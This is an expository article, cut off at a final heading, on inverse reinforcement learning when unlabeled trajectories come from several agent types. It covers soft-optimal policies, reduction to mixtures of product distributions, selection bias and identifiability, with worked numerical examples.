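# Learning several hidden reward functions from mixed trajectory data

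## What does it mean to learn several rewards from mixed trajectories?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function, a numerical account of what an agent wants, from a record of the agent's behavior. Most early methods assumed that the whole record came from an agent with a single reward, an assumption that *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) described as hard to meet in practice. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) gave the example of a railway station. Travelers buy tickets and walk to their trains, while people who have come to collect a passenger wait somewhere visible. A camera records them all, with no label for each person's goal. Learning several rewards from mixed trajectories means working out, from a record like this, what the different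 rewards are and what share of the agents pursues each.

### Decision processes, policies and rewards

The usual model of the setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states and a set of actions, both finite here. The transition probability P(s'|s,a) is the probability that the next state is s' after action a in state s, regardless of anything earlier in the history. The reward function r(s,a) assigns a number to each action in each state. The discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, gives a reward t steps ahead a weight of γ^t.

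Because actions change the state, the action with the best immediate reward may be a poor choice in the long run. *TRAIL-IRL* (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026) illustrates this with a migrating bird. Flying on brings the bird closer to its destination but uses energy, while stopping to feed delays it but restores the reserves it needs later.

A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state, which is the same at every visit to that state. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of one agent's states and actions, τ = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, …, s_T). The value of a policy is the average discounted sum of rewards it earns. Reinforcement learning starts from rewards and looks for a policy of high value. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from behaviour and looks for the reward that best explains it (Arora and Doshi, 2018, *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

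There are several reasons to infer a reward instead of simply copying the behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave two in 2000, which the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes: to model human and animal learning, and to obtain a reward for training a capable artificial agent. They added that a reward is often a much more compact description of behaviour than a policy. Arora and Doshi, following Russell, point out that a slight change in the transition probabilities can make a learned policy useless but leave the reward as good as before. In a well-known application, researchers inferred a helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight, then used the resulting reward to train a remote-controlled helicopter in advanced manoeuvres.

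### Soft-optimal behaviour

Real agents sometimes take inferior actions. A model that assumes the agent maximises value exactly gives those actions probability zero, so a single one would rule out the true reward. The problem is usually fixed by adding a bonus for randomness to the agent's objective. The bonus is the entropy of its action choice, H = −Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s), weighted by a temperature λ > 0. Entropy is zero when the agent is certain to take one action and largest when all actions are equally likely.

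Write Q(s,a) for the long-run value of taking action a in state s and behaving well afterwards. In each state the agent then picks action probabilities that maximise the average of Q plus λH. The solution makes each probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/λ), and the maximum itself equals λ times the logarithm of the sum of those exponentials. This gives three equations:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) V(s')

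V(s) = λ log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/λ)

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ)

Together, the equations for Q and V are the soft Bellman equation, and π is the soft-optimal policy. The ordinary Bellman equation has a maximum over actions in place of the logarithmic expression for V. The two differ by at most λ log|A|, where |A| is the number of actions, so a soft-optimal agent with a low temperature is close to an ordinary maximiser. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves for λ = 1 that the soft Bellman equation has exactly one solution. Substituting a guess for Q into the right-hand side multiplies its largest error by at most γ, so repeated substitution converges to the solution.

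If flying south has long-run value 0.8 for a bird and staying put has 0.2, the bird flies south with probability 0.998 at λ = 0.1. At λ = 1, the probability is only 0.65, although the bird ranks the two actions the same way.

Economists derived the same model from different assumptions and call it dynamic discrete choice. Their agent always takes the best action, but its payoffs include private random shocks the observer cannot see. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the choice probabilities are identical, and Kang shows that no one could distinguish the two accounts from records of states and actions. Econometric results about which rewards the data can identify therefore also apply to IRL.

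### The problem with hidden types

Suppose now that the population has K types. Type k has a reward r_k, which leads to a policy π_k, and a mixing weight w_k, with the weights summing to one. Each agent belongs to type k with probability w_k, and that type's policy produces the agent's whole trajectory. The record holds the states and actions and omits the type. With μ(s_0) for the probability of the starting state, a trajectory has probability

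P(τ) = μ(s_0) Σ_k w_k Π_t π_k(a_t|s_t) P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t).

The observer knows the states, actions, discount factor and transition probabilities, which are the same for all agents. Because the agents share an environment, the observer can pool their data to estimate the transition probabilities, which makes this assumption less demanding. The policies, rewards and mixing weights are unknown, and in many applications so is K. The numbering of the types is arbitrary, so no method can recover it.

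Zhu and colleagues state a more general version in which agents with the same reward may also differ in temperature. The version with one common temperature is a special case and the natural place to start.

Sharing the transition probabilities has a useful consequence. They appear as the same factor for every type, so they cancel when Bayes' rule turns the formula around:

P(type k | τ) = w_k Π_t π_k(a_t|s_t) / Σ_j w_j Π_t π_j(a_t|s_t).

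All the evidence about an agent's type comes from the actions it chose in the states it reached. The chance outcomes that led it to those states are not evidence in themselves.

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues observe that if the trajectories were labelled by type, the problem would split into K ordinary IRL problems, but that unlabelled trajectories are much easier to obtain. With labels, the mixing weights could also be found by counting. Arora, Banerjee and Doshi (2020), in *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL*, studied the problem in an onion-processing shed attached to a farm. Workers there sometimes inspected onions by picking up a few and looking closely, and sometimes by rolling many of them over without lifting any, which was faster but less accurate. The researchers modelled the two techniques as two MDPs that differ only in the weights on the reward features.

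### Labels, policies, rewards

"Solving" the problem can mean three different things, and it pays to keep them apart because methods that achieve one may fail at another.

The most modest aim is to label each trajectory by type, which is enough for some purposes. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues had surveillance in mind, where the task is to class people's behaviour as normal or threatening. Labelling does not require a model of decisions, since one can group paths by their shape. But different paths can come from the same reward. Zhu and colleagues imagine two shoppers who want to reach the same electronics store, one of whom walks straight there while the other keeps wandering into side corridors. A method that compares shapes may well put them in separate groups.

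Recovering each type's policy is more demanding because it requires estimating the probability of every action in every state. With correct labels, one could estimate these probabilities by counting actions within each group, but only in states that the group visits often enough. A policy is enough to predict how the same kind of agent will act in the same environment.

Recovering each type's reward is harder still, for a different reason. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) stresses that distinct rewards can produce exactly the same choice probabilities, and hence the same likelihood for any data. Even perfect knowledge of a policy therefore leaves its reward partly undetermined. The crudest example is a reward of zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal in the ordinary sense. The soft-optimal model removes this ambiguity,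 because a soft-optimal agent with zero reward would choose evenly among all actions. But it does not remove subtler ones such as potential shaping, which changes the reward without changing the policy. Yet predicting how agents would behave if the environment changed requires knowing the reward.

The order of difficulty has an exception, because policies and mixing weights can sometimes be learned even when individual trajectories can't be labelled. A short trajectory may be impossible to label even for someone who knows every policy exactly. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues found an ambiguous case on a small grid with puddles, using five trajectories from an expert who avoided the puddles and seven from one who ignored them. After the first round of their clustering procedure (a form of expectation-maximization), one of the seven had probability 0.3 of belonging to the expert who avoided puddles.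 That is a sensible answer, and a hard label would have hidden the uncertainty.

### What goes wrong with a single reward

Treating the mixed record as the work of one agent can produce a reward that describes none of the agents. For example, if half the agents always turn left at a fork and half always turn right, and the two roads are otherwise alike, the pooled policy takes each turn with probability 1/2. Under the soft-optimal model, the difference in value between the two turns is λ log(π(left)/π(right)), which is zero for this policy. The inferred reward therefore implies no preference between the turns, although every agent has one.

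A soft-optimal agent gives every action some probability, so suppose each agent takes its preferred turn 99 times in 100 rather than always. The true difference in value between left and right is then about +4.6λ for agents that prefer left and −4.6λ for those that prefer right. Pooling equal numbers of each still gives zero. If 70% of the agents prefer left, pooling gives about +0.8λ, which makes the share of agents that prefer left look like one agent's mild preference for left.

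The data can reveal the error if they track each agent for long enough. If every agent in the evenly split population passes two such forks, the pooled policy predicts that half of them will turn different ways at the two forks, but only about 2% do. If each agent had passed only one fork, the data would have looked the same as data from agents who chose by tossing a coin.

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues measured how much pooling hurts performance in a simulated motorway. One person drove in the styles of four experts, who differed in whether they avoided or sought collisions and whether they minded leaving the road. The learner then had to act well under the reward behind a new trajectory from the "student", who avoids collisions and does not mind going off-road. A learner that first clustered the old trajectories by reward made much better use of them than one that treated them all as coming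 from a single expert. The experiment is small, with one person playing all four experts and only one kind of driver as the test, but the result is what one would expect from the fork.

### When pooling works

Pooling is sometimes reasonable. Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, study agents whose rewards are noisy versions of a common one. Each reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and agent i has weights θ_i = θ + η_i, where θ is shared and η_i is random noise. The aim is to find a policy that earns a high reward under θ. Their method pools the trajectories and looks for a policy with the same average discounted features as the pool, which two standard IRL algorithms already do. Since reward is linear in the features, two policies with the same feature averages earn the same reward.

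They prove two things about this. The pooled policy comes within ε of the value of the average agent, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of agents n and the length L of each trajectory satisfy

n ≥ 72 d ln(2/δ) / (ε²(1−γ)²) and L ≥ log(3√d / ((1−γ)ε)) / log(1/γ).

With three features, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to roughly 80,000 agents and 38 steps each. Noothigattu and colleagues concede that the number of agents may be large, and mention an earlier system built on the ethical judgements of 1.3 million people. They also show that the average agent is nearly optimal for θ when the noise is small. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the expected shortfall is at most proportional to dσ.

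More data does not remove that shortfall, and in the worst case no method can. They construct a problem with one state and three actions in which each action is best for exactly a third of the agents, although only one is best by the common reward. Different common rewards, each favouring a different action, produce the same even split, so an observer could not tell which common reward is the true one even with data from infinitely many agents.

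The guarantee about matching the average agent holds for any collection of rewards, including those at the fork, but the claim that the average agent does well requires the rewards to be close together. Noothigattu and colleagues warn that pooling agents with "wildly divergent" rewards may not yield coherent behaviour. At the fork, pooling reproduces the average agent, which turns left half the time. If the preferred turn is worth 1 and the other 0, that policy earns 0.5 for either type, whereas each type's own policy earns 0.99.

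## How do mixed trajectories become a mixture of product distributions?

Pooling hid the types at the fork because it averaged the agents' choices separately at each state. The evidence for types is in how an agent's choices at different states are correlated. Statisticians model data with this pattern as a mixture of product distributions.

A product distribution is a joint distribution whose coordinates are independent. *Identification of Mixtures of Discrete Product Distributions* (Gordon, Jahn and colleagues, 2023) describes a mixture of these distributions as a population made up of K sub-populations of unknown size. An observer samples individuals and records n yes-or-no variables for each. Within a sub-population the variables are independent, and each has its own probability of yes, but the observer never learns which sub-population an individual belongs to. The problem is to recover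 the sub-populations' sizes and probabilities from these records. Researchers have studied it for almost thirty years, so there is a good deal of theory for any data that fit the model.

Raw trajectories do not fit a mixture of product distributions, because an agent's actions influence which states it visits later. The reduction removes that influence. It is easiest to start with a case where actions do not affect later states.

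### Three decisions

Suppose every agent faces the same three yes-or-no decisions in the same order, and its answers do not affect where it goes next. The population has two types. Type A has mixing weight 0.6 and says yes with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 at the three decisions. Type B has mixing weight 0.4 and says yes with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

Given the type, the three answers are independent. An agent of type A therefore says yes three times with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504, and an agent of type B with probability 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.024. An observer who cannot see the types finds three yeses in a share of the agents equal to

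0.6 × 0.504 + 0.4 × 0.024 = 0.312.

The same calculation gives the other seven patterns.

| Answers | From type A | From type B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | 0.3024 | 0.0096 | 0.312 |
| yes, yes, no | 0.1296 | 0.0144 | 0.144 |
| yes, no, yes | 0.0756 | 0.0224 | 0.098 |
| yes, no, no | 0.0324 | 0.0336 | 0.066 |
| no, yes, yes | 0.0336 | 0.0384 | 0.072 |
| no, yes, no | 0.0144 | 0.0576 | 0.072 |
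| no, no, yes | 0.0084 | 0.0896 | 0.098 |
| no, no, no | 0.0036 | 0.1344 | 0.138 |

The observer sees only the last column. Adding its first two rows shows that 0.456 of the agents say yes to both of the first two decisions. Similar sums show that 0.62, 0.60 and 0.58 of the agents say yes to the first, second and third decisions. If all agents followed one policy, the share saying yes to both of the first two would be 0.62 × 0.60 = 0.372, which is 0.084 lower than the actual share. With two types, this difference always equals the product of the two mixing weights and the gaps between the types' probabilities of saying yes at the two decisions, here 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.5. It would be zero if A and B had the same probability of saying yes at either decision.

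Shares such as 0.62, 0.456 and 0.312 are moments, which are averages over the data of products of observed quantities. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the product of an agent's first two answers is 1 only when both are yes, and its average over the agents is 0.456. The moment for any set of decisions is the sum over types of w_k times the product of type k's probabilities of yes at those decisions. All the moments together determine every entry in the last column of the table, so they contain all the information in the record about the types.

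Decisions with more than two options need little extra work because, as Gordon and colleagues note, variables with finitely many values reduce to yes-or-no variables. For example, one could ask whether a migrating bird flew south or did something else.

### Dividing out the environment

Now let actions affect later states. In the formula for the probability of a trajectory, each type's product contains two factors per step, one for the agent's choice and one for the environment's response. The environment's factors are the same for every type, so they can move outside the sum:

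P(τ) = [μ(s_0) Π_t P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)] × Σ_k w_k Π_t π_k(a_t|s_t).

Write C(τ) for the bracket, the part due to chance in the environment. The observer knows C(τ) for every trajectory and can estimate P(τ) by the share of agents with that trajectory. Dividing one by the other leaves

G(τ) = P(τ) / C(τ) = Σ_k w_k Π_t π_k(a_t|s_t).

For a fixed list of states, G is a mixture of product distributions over action sequences. Each type's action probabilities in a state sum to 1, so the values of G over all action sequences also sum to 1. Within each type, the actions are independent. Another list of states gives another such mixture, with the same mixing weights and with action probabilities from the same policies. The three-decision example has only one list of states and C(τ) = 1, so G equals P.

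Economists took this step before IRL researchers did. Kasahara and Shimotsu (2009), in *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, used it to find out when panel data, which record the choices of the same people or firms over several periods, determine the separate policies. Peter Hall and Xiao-Hua Zhou had already analysed mixtures of two types whose coordinates are independent within each type. Kasahara and Shimotsu objected in their working paper, *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices* (2006), that independence is unrealistic for choices over time, and they recovered it by dividing by the transition probabilities.

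The derivation requires all types of agent to share the same transition probabilities. If these probabilities differed by type, they would depend on k, and we could not factor them out of the sum. The derivation also requires that an agent's action depend on the past only through the current state.

The assumption that all types start from the same distribution μ matters less. Kasahara and Shimotsu drop it, because in most panels people were already making choices before the recording began. A bus with a very old engine, for example, probably belongs to an operator who replaces engines late. If type k has its own starting distribution μ_k, the observer divides by the transition probabilities alone, and w_k μ_k(s_0) replaces w_k. For each starting state, the result is still a mixture of products, up to a constant, but its weights are the shares of each type among the agents who start there.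 Summing w_k μ_k(s_0) over all starting states gives back w_k.

A related result swaps the roles of actions and rewards. In a reward-mixing MDP, the environment draws a hidden reward function at the start of each episode, and the learner chooses actions and observes the rewards. *Reward-Mixing MDPs with a Few Latent Contexts are Learnable* (2022) applies theory developed for mixtures of discrete product distributions to these rewards, and fits a model by matching its moments to those in the data.

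### A table of actions for each agent

We can picture G by imagining that each agent fills in a table before it sets out. The table has a row for each state, with an entry for the first visit, another for the second, and so on. An agent of type k draws every entry in row s independently from π_k(·|s). Each time it arrives in a state, it takes the action in that row's next unused entry. The resulting trajectories have the same distribution as if the agent had chosen each action on arrival, because the entries are independent draws and the agent uses each one at most once.

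The complete tables are samples from a mixture of product distributions because all entries in a table are independent given the agent's type. The observer sees only the entries that an agent used. G(τ) is the share of all agents whose tables contain the actions in τ at the corresponding entries, whether or not those agents reached the relevant states. C(τ) is the probability that an agent with those entries follows exactly the path τ. Dividing the share of agents who followed τ by C(τ) therefore gives G(τ).

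Fortini, Ladelli and colleagues (2002), in *On mixtures of distributions of Markov chains*, study such a table for Markov chains, which move randomly between states with fixed probabilities and involve no actions. Each row corresponds to one state, and its nth entry is the state that follows the nth visit to that state. A special symbol fills the places after the last visit. They prove Bruno de Finetti's 1959 conjecture that a process is a mixture of Markov chains that keep returning to their starting state if and only if shuffling the entries within each row leaves the distribution of the table unchanged.

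Shuffling is harmless for trajectories too. Within a row every entry comes from the same distribution, so the order in which an agent took its actions in a state contains no information about its type. With N(s,a) for the number of times that it took action a in state s,

G(τ) = Σ_k w_k Π_{s,a} π_k(a|s)^N(s,a).

An observer needs to keep only these counts from a trajectory, apart from the path information that goes into C(τ). *De Finetti's Theorem for Markov Chains* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1980) gave a similar characterisation of mixtures of Markov chains. It showed that a process that keeps returning to its starting state is such a mixture exactly when any two paths with the same starting state and transition counts are equally probable.

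The condition about returning is necessary. Fortini and colleagues construct a process that follows either 0, 1, 0, 0, 2 or 0, 0, 1, 0, 2 with equal probability, then stays in state 2. Both paths contain the same transitions, but no mixture of Markov chains could produce them. The process always moves to state 2 after its third visit to state 0, whereas a chain with a fixed probability of making that move would sometimes make it earlier. Similarly, a policy that is the same at every visit cannot describe people who walk exactly three laps of a park before going home, because their choice depends on how many laps they have walked.

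When an agent's policy is fixed, each return to a state gives another independent draw from that state's action distribution. Zhu and colleagues give an example on a grid of 25 cells, in which a path of nine actions passes through cell 13 twice, leaving northwest the first time and northeast the second. The observer sees nine actions taken from eight different cells, and cell 13 contributes π_k(NW|13) π_k(NE|13) to the product for type k.

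Repeated visits also provide moments that single visits cannot. Chen and Moitra (2018), in *Beyond the Low-Degree Algorithm*, point out that squaring a variable that is always 0 or 1 leaves it unchanged, so one observation per coordinate never yields the average of a squared probability. A second visit provides that average. If the agents in the example met the first decision twice, the share that said yes both times would be 0.6 × 0.9² + 0.4 × 0.2² = 0.502. A population with one policy and the same overall rate of yes would give 0.62², or about 0.38. The two answers are independent only within a type. In the mixed population, a yes on the first visit makes a yes on the second more likely because it makes type A more likely.

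### Why conditioning on the visited states gives the wrong weights

In the three-decision example, every agent passes through the same states, so instead of dividing by C(τ), one could select the agents who passed through a certain list of states and study their actions directly. This fails when actions affect states, because the selected agents are no longer a fair sample of the population.

Now the first two decisions and the action probabilities of A and B stay the same, but the route between the decisions changes. An agent that says yes at the first decision reaches the second with probability 0.9, and an agent that says no reaches it with probability 0.1. Agents that don't reach it go somewhere else.

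| First answer | Second answer | Share of all agents | Share of those who reach the second decision | Share of all agents after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.4104 | 0.689 | 0.456 |
| yes | no | 0.1476 | 0.248 | 0.164 |
| no | yes | 0.0144 | 0.024 | 0.144 |
| no | no | 0.0236 | 0.040 | 0.236 |

The last column is the third column with its first two shares divided by 0.9 and the other two by 0.1. It matches the original example, in which everyone reached the second decision.

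Selecting only the agents who reach the second decision changes the mix of types. An agent of type A reaches it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and an agent of type B with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. Type A is 60% of the population but 0.492/0.596, or about 83%, of those who arrive. In general, selecting on a list of states multiplies each weight w_k by the probability that type k passes through those states, then rescales the weights to sum to one.

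The estimated policies are also wrong. Among type B agents who reach the second decision, 69% said yes at the first, compared with 20% of all type B agents. The mistake is hard to notice because the selected data are still a mixture of product distributions. Given the type and the list of states, the actions remain independent. A method for such mixtures would run without difficulty on the selected agents, but it would estimate that most of the population is type A and that even type B agents usually say yes.

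Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, distinguish ordinary conditioning from causal conditioning. Ordinary conditioning takes the probability of each action given all the states in the record, including later ones. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also identifies the flaw in this, which is that the agent did not have the later states when it acted. Causal conditioning takes the probability of each action given only the states and actions up to that moment. Ziebart and colleagues observe that any joint distribution of states and actions is the product of two causally conditioned parts, one for the actions and one for the states. Here the part for the states is C(τ), so G(τ) is the causally conditioned probability of the actions.

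For a mixed population, this probability depends on earlier actions because they are evidence about the agent's type. An agent says yes at the second decision with probability 0.456/0.62 ≈ 0.74 if it said yes at the first, and with probability 0.144/0.38 ≈ 0.38 if it said no. Each factor reduces to π_k(a_t|s_t) only within a type.

The correction reduces precision somewhat. With 10,000 agents, about 4,104 would reach the second decision and say yes both times, and their corrected share would have a standard error of about 0.005. Only about 144 would say no, reach the second decision anyway and then say yes. Dividing their share by 0.1 multiplies its sampling error by ten, so the corrected share of 0.144 has a standard error of about 0.012, more than twice that of the first group, even though the share is much smaller. C(τ) is a product over steps, so in a random environment it can become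 tiny for long paths.

### Paths that the environment forbids

If an agent that says no at the first decision can never reach the second, the estimates in the last two rows of the table become zero divided by zero. The moments still exist, in the sense that 0.144 of the agents have a no and then a yes in their tables, but these agents can't show both entries, however many trajectories the observer collects.

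The loss affects other moments too. When every path is possible, the observer can drop a decision from the product by adding G over both answers, because the probabilities of yes and no sum to 1. In the table above, 0.456 + 0.144 gives 0.60, the share of all agents with a yes at the second decision. If the path after no is closed, the observer cannot compute this sum. From these two decisions alone, the observer can only place the share between 0.456 and 0.836, because the 38% of agents who said no could have had anything in the second row of their tables.

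Kasahara and Shimotsu avoid the problem in their main results by assuming that every state can follow every state and action. They then relax the assumption for John Rust's model of a bus operator, who decides in each period whether to replace an engine. The state is the mileage since the last replacement, in whole units. If the operator keeps an engine at mileage 50, the next state is 50, 51 or 52. If the operator replaces it, the next state is 1, 2 or 3. The operator therefore cannot replace one engine at 50 and another at 51 in the next period. A longer record could include both replacements, but only if the operator kept the new engine at a series of lower mileages in between, and the probabilities of those decisions stay in the product.

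Their remedy is to use only combinations of states that the environment allows. Summing over the last period is always safe because nothing follows it, so one can drop periods from the end of the record. In the shortened record, they fix the first and last states and vary the ones between. Suppose the operator keeps the engine throughout and the mileage starts at h. The second state can be h or h + 1, the third h + 1 or h + 2, and the fourth h + 2. Every combination of these is possible, and comparing them shows how the types differ at nearby mileages.

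Deterministic environments are the extreme case. At an interior cell of the grid in Zhu and colleagues, each of the nine actions leads to a different cell, so the list of states determines the actions. Selecting agents by their states would leave no variation in their actions. Division still works, but it gives a single moment for each possible path rather than a distribution over action sequences. Adding the previous action to the state, a standard way to model habits, has the same effect because each state then records the action before it.

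### Optimal agents and subcubes

Soft-optimal agents give every action some probability, so their action probabilities can lie anywhere strictly between 0 and 1. If each state has two actions, yes and no, and agents break ties evenly, then an agent who maximises exactly has only three possible probabilities of saying yes: 1 if yes is better, 0 if no is better, and 1/2 if the two are equally good.

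Breaking ties evenly is a separate assumption. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) makes a weaker one, that an agent gives some probability to every optimal action and that the set of optimal actions determines the policy. Zhu and colleagues remark that the choice between tied actions may remain random as a soft-optimal agent's temperature falls to zero, but the split need not become even. Suppose that two actions have the same long-run reward, and that the first leads to a state with two tied actions while the second leads to a state with one clearly best action. The bonus for randomness makes the first action more attractive by γλ log 2 if the later tie splits evenly and the two routes are otherwise alike. Dividing by λ cancels the temperature, so the ratio of the first action's probability to the second's tends to 2^γ. With γ = 0.9,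 the agent takes the first action about 65% of the time however low the temperature becomes.

With even tie-breaking, the agents' tables follow what Chen and Moitra call a mixture of subcubes. It has K mixing weights and K centres, each a list of n numbers from the set {0, 1/2, 1}. Each sample comes from picking a centre according to the weights, then drawing each coordinate independently with the probability that the centre gives. The name is geometric, since the possible answers to three yes-or-no decisions correspond to the eight corners of a cube. A type with probabilities (1, 1/2, 0) uses the two corners at the ends of one edge equally often, and a type with (1, 1/2, 1/2) uses the four corners of a face. Restricting the probabilities to three values makes the distribution much easier to learn than a general mixture of products.

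Treating the data as a mixture of subcubes does not make the types easier to recover. Chen and Moitra stress that different collections of subcubes, even with different values of K, can produce exactly the same distribution. For example, at the single fork, equal numbers of agents who always turn left and agents who always turn right form a mixture of two subcubes with centres 1 and 0. Agents who toss a coin form one subcube with centre 1/2 and produce the same distribution of turns. The two populations could be distinguished if each agent visited the fork a second time.

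## How much behaviour must be seen before the separate policies are determined?

Suppose the observer sees only a limited stretch of each agent's behaviour, but the population is infinitely large and the observer knows the exact probability of every possible trajectory. The mixture is identifiable if only one set of policies and mixing weights could have produced those probabilities, apart from the naming of the types. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, describe identifiability as a prerequisite for estimation. If two sets of policies predict exactly the same data, observing more agents cannot distinguish them.

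### Two decisions are too few

In the running example, 60% of agents are type A and 40% are type B. We can compare their first two decisions with those of an alternative population, in which half the agents say yes with probability 0.92 at the first decision and 0.88 at the second, and the other half say yes with probability 0.32 at both.

| Share of agents who say yes | Original population | Rival population |
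|---|---|---|
| at the first decision | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62 | 0.5 × 0.92 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.62 |
| at the second decision | 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60 | 0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.60 |
| at both | 0.6 × 0.72 + 0.4 × 0.06 = 0.456 | 0.5 × 0.8096 + 0.5 × 0.1024 = 0.456 |

These three shares fix the frequencies of all four answer patterns, so the two populations produce identical data, including a covariance of 0.084 between the answers. Many other two-type populations produce the same data, because such a population has five unknowns (four probabilities and one weight) and the data give only three equations.

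Offering more options at each decision does not help determine the separate policies. With four options at each of two decisions, the data give 15 equations for 13 unknowns. But Kasahara and Shimotsu report in *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models* that the solutions form a continuum. The joint probabilities of the two decisions make up a matrix, which generally has many factorisations.

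Two decisions give a lower bound on K, the number of types. Each type contributes a matrix of rank one, so the rank of the whole matrix cannot exceed K. In the example, the determinant is 0.456 × 0.236 − 0.164 × 0.144 = 0.084. Because this is not zero, there must be at least two types. Kasahara and Shimotsu add that the rank equals the smallest number of types that fits the matrix when that number is three or less, but may be lower than that number when it is greater than three.

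The third decision rules out the rival population. The covariance between the third decision and the first is 0.0504, and between the third and the second it is 0.036. The two halves of the rival population would need yes-probabilities 0.336 apart at the third decision to match the first covariance, but 0.257 apart to match the second. More generally, the three covariances determine the gap between two types at every decision once the weights are known, and the share of agents who say yes three times determines the weights. This works only if the types differ at all three decisions. If they acted alike at the third, its covariances with the other two would be zero and it would not help separate the types.

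### A branching maze

Longer trajectories are not always enough to determine the separate policies. In a maze whose corridors fork and never rejoin, there is only one way to reach each state, so a single policy can reproduce any mixture of policies exactly.

To construct it, let G_k(s) be the product of type k's action probabilities along the only path to state s, with G_k = 1 at the start. Let M(s) = Σ_k w_k G_k(s). In each state that agents can reach, define the pooled policy as

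π̄(a|s) = Σ_k w_k G_k(s) π_k(a|s) / M(s).

This is the share of agents who take action a among those who arrive at s. If action a leads from s to s', then G_k(s') = G_k(s) π_k(a|s), because there is no other way to reach s'. The numerator is therefore M(s'), and the pooled probability of the action is M(s')/M(s). Multiplying these ratios along a trajectory cancels everything except the last numerator and the first denominator, which is 1:

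Π_t π̄(a_t|s_t) = M(s_T) = Σ_k w_k Π_t π_k(a_t|s_t).

The right-hand side equals the mixture's prediction, so even an observer with unlimited data from the maze could not tell whether the data came from one type or from fifty.

In the running example, suppose agents that say yes at the first decision make the second decision in one room, and agents that say no make it in another. A single type of agent that says yes with probability 0.62 at the start, 0.74 in one room and 0.38 in the other generates the same data as types A and B. If both answers lead to the same room, a single type can't generate that data, because its policy must use the same probability there whatever the agent did earlier. The evidence for more than one type therefore comes from states that agents can reach in several ways or more than once.

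Mazaheri, Gordon and colleagues (2023) make the corresponding point about causal graphs in *Causal Discovery in Mixtures of Populations*. If every variable may depend directly on all the earlier ones, one homogeneous population can produce any joint distribution. Adding past actions to the state to model an agent's habits makes an environment more like the maze, and if the state includes the whole history, every environment becomes such a maze.

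### Identical types, unvisited states and too many types

Two types with the same policy are indistinguishable, even if their rewards differ. *The Identification of Discrete Mixture Models* (Gordon, 2023) gives the example of three coins that an experimenter picks equally often, two of them fair and one that lands heads a quarter of the time. The data determine the combined weight of the fair coins, 2/3, but not how it is divided between them. It is therefore sensible to count agent types with the same policy as one type.

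The problem is harder if the policies differ only where behaviour is not observed. If a station's camera covers the entrance but not the platforms, two groups of travellers who behave differently only on the platforms will look like one group, however long the camera records.

A type may also never visit some states that other types do. This can happen if each type has its own starting states, or if the agents maximise exactly. Soft-optimal agents of every type can reach the same states if they start in the same place. A type's policy remains unknown in the states it never visits, although the rest of the mixture may still be identifiable.

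The observer must also limit K in advance. Mazaheri and colleagues point out that 2^n types can reproduce any distribution of n yes-or-no answers, with one type for each pattern of answers. The data from the three-decision example could come from eight types, each always giving a different pattern of answers and weighted by how often that pattern occurs. *On identifiability of mixtures of independent distribution laws* (2014) shows that, without a limit on the number of types, no finite collection of variables can identify the mixture in general.

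### Where the number 2K − 1 comes from

The simplest case with K types is repeated visits to one state with two actions, yes and no. After n visits, the only useful information about each agent is how many times it chose yes. The shares of agents with each count give n independent frequencies. The unknowns are K probabilities of choosing yes and K − 1 weights, so the number of frequencies equals the number of unknowns when n = 2K − 1.

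A short argument proves that the solution is unique, which a count like this does not. Suppose two populations, each with K types, give the same data over 2K − 1 visits. Together they contain at most 2K different yes-probabilities. For any one of these, there is a polynomial of degree at most 2K − 1 that is zero at all the others but not at that one. The polynomial's average over a population depends only on the moments up to order 2K − 1, which are the same for both populations, so that probability must have the same weight in both. This holds for every probability, so the two populations are identical.

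One visit fewer is not enough. In *On the Identifiability of Finite Mixtures of Finite Product Measures*, Tahmasebi, Motahari and Maddah-Ali (2018) construct counterexamples for every K, using alternate binomial coefficients as weights. For K = 3, their construction gives populations such as these.

| Population | Yes-probabilities | Mixing weights |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 1/16, 10/16, 5/16 |
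| Second | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | 5/16, 10/16, 1/16 |

The two populations have no policy in common, but over four visits every pattern of answers is equally frequent in both. For example, 5.66% of agents in each population say yes all four times. Over five visits the frequencies differ slightly, with 3.0720% of agents saying yes every time in the first population and 3.0795% in the second. An observer who knew the exact probabilities could tell the populations apart, but the difference is only 75 agents in a million.

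The result assumes that the observer knows K. Gordon notes that checking K from the data requires 2K visits. For instance, with K = 1, one visit gives the only type's policy, but any population would fit a single visit equally well. A second visit would show whether the agents have the same policy.

### Different decisions

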